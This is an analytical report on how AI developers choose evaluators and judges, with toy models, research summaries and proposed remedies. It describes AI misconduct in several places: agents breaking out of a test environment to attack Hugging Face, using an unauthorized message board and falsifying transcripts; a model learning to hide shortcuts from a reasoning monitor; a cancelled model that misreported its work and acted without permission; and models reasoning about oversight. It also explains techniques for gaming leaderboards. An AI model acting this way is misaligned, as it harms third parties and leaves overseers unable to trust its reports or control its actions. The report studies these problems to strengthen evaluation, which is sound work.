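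Anthropic has also allowed criticism. The METR researcher who spent three weeks testing its monitoring systems discovered several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported in March 2026. In a later assessment, METR questioned Anthropic's wording. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it judged more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above two was plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

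Anthropic's statement was accurate, but it presented the more reassuring side of a question that was almost evenly balanced. METR had enough access to notice this and was free to say so. However, as Brinsa objects, readers got METR's verdict without most of the evidence behind it, so they still had to trust METR's judgment.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR publicly called for independent investigations of such incidents, and that OpenAI announced it would work with METR on one. OpenAI commissioned the investigation of its own incident from METR and Redwood Research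 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions. Six were similar to questions METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed that they could describe the main terms, and it could redact any other non-public information.

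OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, and the investigators' analysis supported this. But agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date, and the investigation did not cover that. It also did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate, so the investigators could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented what the agents did.

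Within these limits, OpenAI was more forthcoming than a company seeking a lenient report would have been. It had planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, but after they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It also replaced a selected set of about 285 transcripts with a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, that about 700 of those agents joined the attack, and that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

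The investigators never had direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, even though Sol accounted for the other 5% of the agents. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Sol was fast, and OpenAI supplied it for free. A model from another company might have been a more independent judge, but OpenAI would have had to agree to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

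Wijk and colleagues also disclosed their incentives. They knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this influenced some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They changed emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI but stood by their substantive conclusions. The investigation is good evidence that a developer can commission an outsider and still get a damaging report. It is weaker evidence about how outsiders would fare in ordinary testing, because Hugging Face had already made the incident public and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. By then, refusing an investigation might have looked worse than the likely findings.

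### What Audit Cards ask for

Outsiders can judge these arrangements only if someone discloses them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of information to accompany every evaluation of an AI system, either as a separate document or within an existing report. It includes who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. The integrity section covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid, including the sources of funding and any incentives attached. Evaluators may redact confidential details.

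Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, by developers and by outside evaluators, and scored each item from 0 (not reported) to 2 (reported comprehensively). Integrity had the lowest average score of any item, 0.15. Three reports, all by developers, gave minimal information about it, and the other 17, including those by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, gave none. The scope of the evaluation averaged 1.25. The scores measure only disclosure, so they don't show whether an evaluation was careful or biased. They also predate METR's 2026 reports, whose notes on independence provide much of the information the integrity item covers.

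Northlake's card might read, "We invited two firms to bid and chose the one that tested our previous model, because it had delivered on time. We paid a fixed fee and had the right to redact confidential information." A reader would learn from these two sentences that there had been another bidder and that Northlake had worked with the winner before. Northlake could add how many serious problems each firm had reported in earlier work for it, and whether it had seen any draft findings before choosing. It would also have to update the card if it ended an engagement early, because a canceled evaluation would leave no report to attach a card to.

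## Whether choosing judges reinforces what training does

Training strengthens whatever the current judge rewards, so a developer that keeps favorable judges helps decide what training strengthens. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how training and the choice of judges could reinforce each other.

### A toy model with two kinds of selection

Suppose a judge scores a model by its quality $q$ plus $b$ times an empty feature $x$, such as padding. The number $b$ measures how lenient the judge is toward padding. Training can add both quality and padding, but each further unit takes more effort than the last, so training maximizes

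$$q + bx - \frac{B}{2}\,(q^2 + x^2)$$

A smaller $B$ makes effort cheaper, which stands for stronger training. The maximum lies at $q = 1/B$ and $x = b/B$, and the judge then gives the trained model a score of

$$q + bx = \frac{1 + b^2}{B}$$

Suppose also that users lose as much from a unit of padding as they gain from a unit of quality, so that the model's true value to them is $q - x$. The old model has neither quality nor padding and scores zero with every judge, so each score below is an improvement over the old model. With $B = 1$, three judges give these results:

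| Judge's leniency $b$ | Quality | Padding | Judge's own score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

A developer that tries all three judges and chooses the one with the best-looking result will end up with the worst judge. The model trained with that judge is no more useful to users than the old model.

Most of the damage comes from combining the choice of a lenient judge with training on that judge. Suppose the developer trains its model with the strictest judge, so that training stops at 0.2 units of padding, and then uses the most lenient judge only for scoring. Because the model has so little padding, its score rises only from 1.04 to 1.20. If the developer also retrains the model with the lenient judge, the score reaches 2.00. Retraining therefore accounts for five-sixths of the gain from switching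 judges.

Stronger training widens the difference. With $B = 0.5$, every score and every true value in the table doubles, so the strictest judge's model leads the most lenient judge's by 1.6 in true value instead of 0.8. The toy model understates one risk of stronger training. In it, stronger training lowers true value only if $b$ is above 1, whereas in real overoptimization quality can rise at first and then fall.

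### When a second judge stops this

The developer in the example lets each judge assess the model trained to please it. It could instead ask one held-out judge to compare the three trained models. If the held-out judge gives padding a weight of $h$, it scores the model trained with leniency $b$ at $(1 + hb)/B$. With $B = 1$:

| Model trained with | Held-out judge rewards padding ($h = 0.5$) | Held-out judge ignores padding ($h = 0$) | Held-out judge penalizes padding ($h = -0.5$) |
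|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.2$ | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| $b = 1$ | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A held-out judge that is half as lenient toward padding as the most lenient training judge still favors the model trained with that judge. A held-out judge that ignores padding scores the models equally, so the developer chooses on price or convenience. The developer is led to the strict training judge only if the held-out judge penalizes padding. The outcome depends on whether the held-out judge shares the training judge's error, which it can do even if it had no part in training. In the GPT-4o case, for instance, users in the A/B test liked the same flattery that thumbs-up ratings had rewarded.

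A small shared error has a small effect on any one decision. If $h$ is 0.05 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the developer picks the most lenient judge over the strictest about 61% of the time, not much more often than chance. With $h$ at 0.5, it does so almost every time.

Real judges have more than one fault, and a held-out judge may catch some and share others. Suppose judge A is lenient toward padding (0.6) and slightly lenient toward confident errors (0.1), while judge B has these values reversed. The models trained with them are equally valuable to users. If the held-out judge penalizes padding by 0.5 and rewards confidence by 0.3, it scores A's model at 0.73 and B's at 1.13. The developer keeps judge B and removes most of the padding, but its model now makes more confident errors, which users find harder to notice.

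*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves a similar condition for best-of-*n* sampling. Picking the top-scoring answer raises the share of faulty answers if faults are more common among higher-scoring answers, lowers it if they are less common, and leaves it unchanged if the score is unrelated to the fault. When selection raises the share, choosing from more answers raises it further.

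They then tested seven methods that train a model on its own outputs or push it to behave consistently, some of which select answers by score. They used 108 open models that they had deliberately given one of several known faults. Some models exploited loopholes in a task, for example, and others agreed when a user gave a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem. The methods generally reduced loophole exploitation, and the two best did so in about 80% of runs. But most runs made the models more sycophantic. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

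Africa and Mani found that training the model on its own answers without selection accounted for much of the improvement, although selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Their results support the idea that selection can remove or entrench a fault, but they do not show how often a company's choice of judges does either, since no company chose a judge in the experiment.

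### What outer selection has done in experiments

A developer that compares trained models and keeps some of them adds an outer loop of selection around training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an outer loop can bring out behavior that training alone does not, even when the scoring method stays the same. It focused on programs that change what they will be tested on instead of getting better at the task. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could learn to predict better, or it could drive away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

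In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly guesses two numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number makes the first one easier to predict next time. Ordinary training, which adjusts the program only to its current errors, almost never led it to exploit this. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies their settings. Large populations often learned to make a bad guess now to make later guesses easier.

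A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did. With the outer loop, agents often cooperated. Larger populations and more frequent selection each made cooperation more common. A different outer loop had the same effect when its horizon was longer than one step, so the result did not depend on population-based training.

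In a simulated news service, the outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Krueger and colleagues saw this faster change only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones caused less change with the outer loop than without it. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that a learner could not benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

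Cooperation and changes to the audience are not faults in themselves, but the training was not meant to produce them. The experiments show that a developer can get unintended behavior just by choosing among results, without changing the score or wanting that behavior. The comparison with a company is limited, because population-based training makes many selections within a single run and copies the winner's parameters directly. It also keeps the measure fixed, while a developer that shops for evaluators changes it. An outer loop is not always necessary for the unintended behavior, since one standard learning method that was supposed to ignore the future failed the second test in three of five runs without one.

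Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated selection over generations of models, as a stand-in for pressure from markets and institutions. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, meaning how well it does on a test, and a true value, meaning its actual effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if the test rewards it but its true value is negative. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two numbers, the probability that a random belief is deceptive is

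$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This is 25% when the test is useless and about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. Models with higher test scores then get more descendants in the next generation.

Eicher ran the simplest version 50 times per setting. The final test scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 whether the test was good or useless, but the average true value was −0.03 with a useless test and 0.40 with a perfect one. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told how good the test was. With the useless test, the share of deceptive beliefs ended at 35%, above its expected starting level of 25%. How strongly selection favored high scorers made little difference to the final true value.

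Selection strength affected test scores more once Eicher added mutation, which gives each new model a few random beliefs to represent changes such as further training. Under strong selection, the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without. With mutation, stronger selection slightly reduced true value, from −0.058 to −0.083, so most of the increase in score did not reflect an increase in true value.

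Eicher also found that when 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. But a belief from the "neutral" cluster also counts as deceptive if its test score happens to be positive and its true value negative. The starting share of deceptive beliefs was therefore probably above 10%, which would make the rise less than threefold.

Eicher compared ways to improve the test. An evaluator that steadily got better at detecting true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points, but it also lowered the average test score by 0.10. A developer that chose the evaluator that gave the highest scores would have rejected this one. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own and lowered true value. Combining both improvements with mutation raised true value by 0.12 and reduced the deceptive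 share by 9 percentage points, with no significant loss of score. A stricter judge therefore need not lower the developer's scores if the models have time and opportunity to improve.

Eicher's simulation had no developers choosing between evaluators, and its evaluators were all alike. It also treated beliefs as separate items with fixed values, which is a large simplification. Eicher, and Krueger and colleagues, both show that selection can favor the wrong thing, but they show this only for models selected with a judge already in place.

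### Training against a detector and rejecting with it

Selection by an organization can also be much safer than selection in training. Suppose a developer has a detector that flags misaligned models, which pursue something other than what their developer intended. The developer can train the model to pass the detector, or finish training, run the detector once and discard any model that fails. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these two uses of the detector are very different.

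Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, each trained according to a different idea, and 100 of the models are aligned. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so it passes 90 of each. If the developer discards models that fail until one passes, the one that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. But if the developer trains the models to pass the detector, and a small change would make a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that change. Every model then passes, and the chance that one is aligned stays near 10%.

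The calculation assumes that the developer draws its candidates at random. In practice, a team that sees a model fail will use the result to decide what to try next, and after enough rounds this starts to resemble training against the detector. The candidates may also succeed or fail together because they use similar ideas. A weak detector also helps little. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejecting the models that fail raises the chance of choosing an aligned model to about 2%.

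A second detector with the same accuracy would raise the chance that a surviving model is aligned from 50% to 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 50%. As with the held-out judge in the toy model, the benefit depends on the errors the two detectors share.

Evaluator shopping undoes the benefit of rejecting models that fail. Suppose the developer gets tired of discarding models and switches to a detector that passes half of the misaligned ones. Of the 1,000 candidates, 90 aligned and 450 misaligned models now pass, so only 17% of the models that pass are aligned. The developer can still truthfully advertise that it discards every model that fails.

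The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against such detectors can be worthwhile, because training against imperfect measures of good behavior can help to produce good behavior. Current models are some evidence for this, since they often behave well even though their developers trained them with imperfect reward models. Training against a detector is most dangerous when a model can pass more easily by hiding a fault than by correcting it.

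Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), for example, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

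Google compared this with a similar run in which it calculated the penalty without using the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. This was a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs.

This is evidence only of gradient-level selection. The model learned to satisfy a judge that read its reasoning, but nobody had chosen that judge for its favorable results. A team that counted only openly discussed shortcuts, however, would have seen a large improvement and might have mistakenly kept the penalty because of it.

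### The case that bad judges get corrected

Optimists can point to several forces that push a developer back toward stricter judges. Users notice many faults that raters missed, and they complain or leave. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days for this reason. Rivals run the benchmarks a developer leaves out, and they gain customers if its models perform worse in use than announced. Researchers audit old benchmarks and write new ones, so a lenient test rarely stays credible. A developer that believes its own inflated results also wastes money, because it builds its next model on faults it will have to fix later.

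Incidents can force developers to change their practices even when tests have looked good. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused training new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly (Fortune, 2026). Outside testers also report unfavorable findings. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

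Developers sometimes also accept unfavorable results from their own tests, even when a lenient judge would have saved them work. In its *Safety overview* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety policy, and that it had significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head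 of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release. OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is the best evidence against the simple version of the worry. OpenAI had a capable model, a launch date and a commercial reason to prefer a more lenient test, but it dropped the model rather than the test. It also used the test as MacDermott recommends, to reject a finished model. But the decision followed a summer of widely reported incidents, when launching another unreliable model would have been unusually damaging. Zeff calls it a rare case. We also can't infer much from one public cancellation about how often developers drop an unfavorable test instead, because they have no reason to announce that.

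Optimists can add that organizations choose judges too rarely to do much harm. A training run may adjust the model many thousands of times, while the company picks a rater pool or an outside evaluator perhaps once per model. Five decisions among eight options each allow about 33,000 combinations, far fewer than the number of ways training can alter a model with billions of parameters. The company can only choose among the judges it is offered, and selection this coarse could not build a complicated fault such as a habit of hiding shortcuts.

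### Why a few choices can still matter

Training produces the fault, so the developer does not have to build it in. In the toy model, the developer makes a single choice, and choosing a judge with a leniency of 1 instead of 0.2 leads to five times as much padding after training. Every later adjustment pushes toward the target that this choice set.

Small choices could also add up over several models. Suppose that before each launch, a developer considers one new judge, which is equally likely to be 0.1 more lenient or 0.1 stricter than the current one, and keeps whichever gives the better-looking result. It accepts only the more lenient candidates, so leniency rises by 0.05 per launch on average. After ten launches, leniency has risen from 0.2 to 0.7 and the model's true value has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, though no single step would have looked alarming.

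Correction can stop this drift, depending on how visible the fault is. Suppose a launch leads to a public failure with a probability equal to the amount of padding, and that after each failure the developer halves its judge's leniency. On average, this lowers leniency by $b \times b/2$ per launch. The upward drift and the correction balance when

$$\frac{b^2}{2} = 0.05, \qquad b \approx 0.32$$

The model's true value then settles at about 0.68, not much worse than at the start. If users notice only one failure in ten, the equilibrium shifts to $b = 1$ and the true value falls to zero. The calculation uses averages and ignores chance, but it shows why both sides can be right about different faults. Complaints would probably limit padding and flattery, but not a habit of behaving well only during tests.

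The actual corrections were also slower and less consistent than the optimists' case suggests. Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened. Competition does not always push toward strictness either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, but a developer that trusts a stricter judge can fall behind one that does not. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

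Correcting one shared error can also create another. Once a developer has a test for sycophancy, its teams will use the results while building models, and some may train on similar examples. The test then gradually becomes less useful as a held-out judge. The model that replaces GPT-6.1 Astra will probably do better on the tests that its predecessor failed, and OpenAI will need other tests to tell whether it is more honest or has only learned to pass the earlier ones.

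### When AI systems do more of the choosing

The argument that organizations choose too rarely assumes that people make the choices. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it says that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Comparing reward models or picking an evaluation set could be among the first components a developer automates, since it involves many similar runs and a number to maximize.

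An automated system can try far more judges than a team of people can. By the formula for the best of several, the most favorable of five judges exceeds the average by 1.16 standard deviations, and the most favorable of 1,000 by about 3.2. The system would also select judges more often. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, larger populations and more frequent selection were the two changes that led to more of the unintended behavior.

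The system that chooses the judges may also share errors with the model being judged. If both come from the same family, it may favor judges that score the family's style highly, simply because it rates their verdicts as sensible. And if the developer trains the system to produce good results, training can reward it for choosing a lenient judge. The distinction between institutional and gradient-level selection would then largely disappear. Models can learn this behavior. When Africa and Mani trained models to exploit loopholes, selecting favorable graders was one of the five tricks in the training examples. The AI Scientist v2, one of the research agents described earlier, may have done something similar when it favored easy benchmarks.

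Models may also become better at telling judges apart. OpenAI reports an increase in what it calls metagaming, where a model reasons about the feedback or oversight it may be under, across several kinds of tests and games. OpenAI stresses that metagaming is not harmful in itself. But a model that can recognize a strict judge could behave well only for that judge, and a developer would then learn less from holding that judge back for testing.

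Automation could also make judge shopping easier to catch. Software can log every judge it tried, whereas people forget why they dropped a vendor or give a better-sounding reason afterwards. A developer can also run the same system twice, with the judges' results swapped, and check whether its choice of the more reliable judge changes, a test that would be hard to run on executives. Whether automation makes the problem worse depends a good deal on whether anyone keeps the logs and reads them.

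### What no study has measured

No published study has measured whether a developer's choice of judges makes its later models worse. The experiments described here either hold the judge fixed and select models, or train one model against one judge. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the judges they drop are stricter than those they keep. No one has estimated how much of a typical judge's leniency a typical held-out judge shares, though the toy model suggests that this matters most. There is also no estimate of how long a bad judge stays in use before users, rivals or incidents expose it, except in cases that became public through such exposure.

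Researchers could study part of this with small models. They could repeat RLHF over several rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did, but choose before each round among reward models with different known faults. In one group of runs, they would keep whichever reward model reported the largest improvement, and in another they would choose at random. A strict judge not used for training or selection would score the models from both groups after every round. If the first group trailed by the same amount each time, choosing judges would only add to the faults that training produces. If the gap grew with each round, and grew more when training was stronger, choosing judges and training would be reinforcing each other.

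## How to take the choice out of the developer's hands

### Publishing every score and fixing the tests in advance

A developer that has to publish every score can't report only the good ones. Before testing variants of a model, it would write down the benchmarks and their versions, the harness, the number of attempts per task and the rule for picking the winner, and deposit this plan with someone who records the date. After the tests, it would publish all the results and explain any departure from the plan. Similarly, since 2005 leading medical journals have published a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients.

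Fixing the candidates in advance has a benefit that one can calculate. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result about $k$ models chosen before anyone sees a score on a test of $n$ questions. The probability that any of the scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

If ten models are tested on the same 4,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that all ten scores are within 2.7 points of what the models would get on unlimited questions of the same kind. With 1,000 models, the margin grows only to 3.6 points. These margins no longer hold if the developer uses earlier scores to design each new model. The error can then grow with the square root of the number of attempts.

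Counting the attempts is hard because a developer with its own copy of a benchmark can run it privately, then register a plan that includes only the tests it did well on. An organization that holds the answers and grades every submission can keep the count itself. Arena already has the scores of the private variants it tests, so it could publish them without any new measurement. For benchmarks whose answers are public, the developer would have to keep a log and let an outsider inspect it.

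Developers have understandable reasons to resist reporting every score. Publishing results for unreleased models would show rivals what a company is working on, and publishing weak results would help competitors that report only their strong ones. The first company to do so would look worse than it is, which is an argument for a rule that binds all developers at once. Some benchmarks also turn out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did, so a plan has to let a developer drop a broken test if it still reports the score.

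Engineers also run benchmarks so often during training that publishing every run would bury the useful results. A workable rule might require a developer to publish results for every variant it could have released, on every test it used to choose between them or to advertise the winner. A developer could still leave out its weaker variants by calling them "experimental."

### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

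A test owner can also limit what developers learn from their scores. Blum and Hardt studied competitions such as those on Kaggle, where contestants receive the test questions without the answers, submit predictions as often as the rules allow, and see a score each time. A contestant can climb such a leaderboard without reading the questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, the contestant can submit random answers, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, tried this on a test with 1,000 questions and raised the score from 50% to 80% within about 1,000 submissions.

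The Ladder is a simple rule that prevents most of this. The leaderboard displays a contestant's best score so far, and changes it only if a new submission beats it by more than a set margin. If $s_t$ is the score of submission $t$, $R_{t-1}$ the displayed score before it and $\eta$ the margin, the new displayed score is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

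With a margin of one point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score needed to change the display | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | none | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | above 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.6 | above 71 | 72 |
| 4 | 72.7 | above 73 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.4 | above 73 | 73 |

After the fourth submission, the contestant knows only that it did not clear 73. It could have scored 72.7 or 40. A contestant making random guesses therefore can't tell which ones were slightly better than average, and the attack depends on that information.

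The displayed score can rise only about 100 times between 0 and 100, however many submissions there are, which limits the number of different histories a contestant could react to. Blum and Hardt count these histories and apply the result for models fixed in advance to all of them together. The error then grows no faster than $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by about 26%, whereas the possible error under Kaggle's method grows tenfold.

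Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin by a statistical test. The rerun covered 1,785 submissions by 200 teams and changed only a few places in the top ten. The competition had little overfitting, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm to honest contestants than that it is needed. Zheng later found a way to exploit this version, though the version with a fixed margin withstood the same kind of attack much better.

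Small tests are a serious obstacle to using the Ladder for AI benchmarks. Zheng estimates that guaranteeing precision to within 10 points takes about 1,000 questions, and to within one point about a million. By that rule, a benchmark with 500 tasks could guarantee precision only to within about 13 points, which is far too coarse to separate the leading models. A randomized version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the error bound for $n$ questions from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, which would reduce the 13 points to about 8, leaving constants aside. These guarantees hold even against a determined cheat, and honest developers would usually see much smaller errors.

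Using several accounts also defeats the rule. Zheng shows that the guaranteed error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and that a contestant who opens a new account for every submission faces an ordinary leaderboard. An AI developer could similarly enter each variant under a different code name, so the operator has to apply the rule to the company as a whole. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking, which doesn't depend on knowing who is behind an account.

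The Ladder stops a developer from learning the quirks of a test, but even when it works perfectly, it doesn't remove the luck in choosing the best of several variants. It works only if the developer can't grade its own answers, which rules out most of the benchmarks in launch tables.

### Private and randomized tests

A developer can't train for specific tasks if it doesn't know which tasks the evaluator will use. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) analyzes this as a game between an evaluator, which wants models that are good at everything people need, and a developer, which wants a high score. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. It first announces how it will select tasks and calculate the score. The developer then decides what to train for, and after that the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the result.

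If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed set can guarantee the best model for users. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret collection, the developer does best by training for every task it thinks might be in the collection, in proportion to how likely each is. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

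Suppose mathematics, coding and medical advice matter equally to users, but the evaluator has tests only for the first two. The developer divides a fixed amount of effort among the three tasks, and its score on each is 100 times the square root of that task's share of the effort.

| What the developer expects | Mathematics | Coding | Medical advice | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published test of mathematics and coding | 71 | 71 | 0 | 47 |
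| A secret test, with a 10% chance of medical advice | 70 | 70 | 16 | 52 |
| A secret test, with all three equally likely | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

In the last two cases, the evaluator gets a model that is better for users, even though the evaluator still has no medical test. This happens only because the developer doesn't know what the collection contains. If the developer found out that the collection had no medical questions, it would go back to ignoring them.

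Truong and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much users lose when the developer's expectations differ from what users need. The limit is loose. In the middle row of the table, it is 93 points, while the actual loss is 6.

Secrecy wears off when the evaluator publishes new results regularly, because each round reveals some of the tasks. An evaluator that uses more tasks per round gets more precise scores but gives away more. In the model, the limit on users' loss grows in proportion to

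$$\frac{kt}{kt + F}$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks revealed per round, $t$ the number of rounds and $F$ the number of tasks that matter. If there are 1,000 such tasks and the evaluator reveals 20 a month, this fraction reaches 19% after a year. Revealing five a month keeps it to 6% but doubles the random error in each month's score.

The evaluator can recover by adding tasks it has neglected, which it might discover through users' complaints, incident reports or reviews of its coverage. Truong and colleagues simulated this over 200 rounds with questions from MMLU-Pro. When the evaluator added such tasks, the loss to users rose at first and then fell; otherwise it kept growing. The worst results came from evaluators that revealed many tasks and rarely updated them. The researchers say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

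The simulation involved no real developers, and the theory depends on developers' beliefs, which outsiders can hardly measure. Adding tests is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Even so, private tests have become common. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, announced on October 27 that 60% of its Intelligence Index now comes from evaluations with private test sets or held-out answers, a majority for the first time. When it released an interim version in September, the company said it was using more private tests to prevent gaming. It runs the coding tasks in its own harness, so developers can't choose a favorable one. Its published method lists which tests are private and how much each counts.

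The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (counting one whose weights were not yet out) grew from 3 points in the previous version of Artificial Analysis's tests to 12 in the new one. It may have grown because developers of open models had tuned them more closely to public tests, but Artificial Analysis also changed the tests' subject matter and difficulty, so the gap doesn't show how much of the earlier scores came from tuning.

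With private tests, readers have to trust the test's owner instead of the developer. Three private benchmarks each make up 15% of the index. Two are Artificial Analysis's own, and the third, FrontierCode 2.0, belongs to Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. Outsiders found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. They can't read Cognition's 132 tasks, or find out whether anyone has shown those tasks to a favored developer. Private tests also aren't completely secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

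Owners could earn some of this trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the tasks before testing begins, which would let others check later whether the tasks had been changed. They could also release old tasks once they have replaced them, list everyone who has seen or paid for the test, and let an outside reviewer check a random sample of the tasks for errors.

### Assigning and paying auditors centrally in Gujarat

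The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than it cost to take the measurements properly, which suggested that many auditors were not taking all of them.

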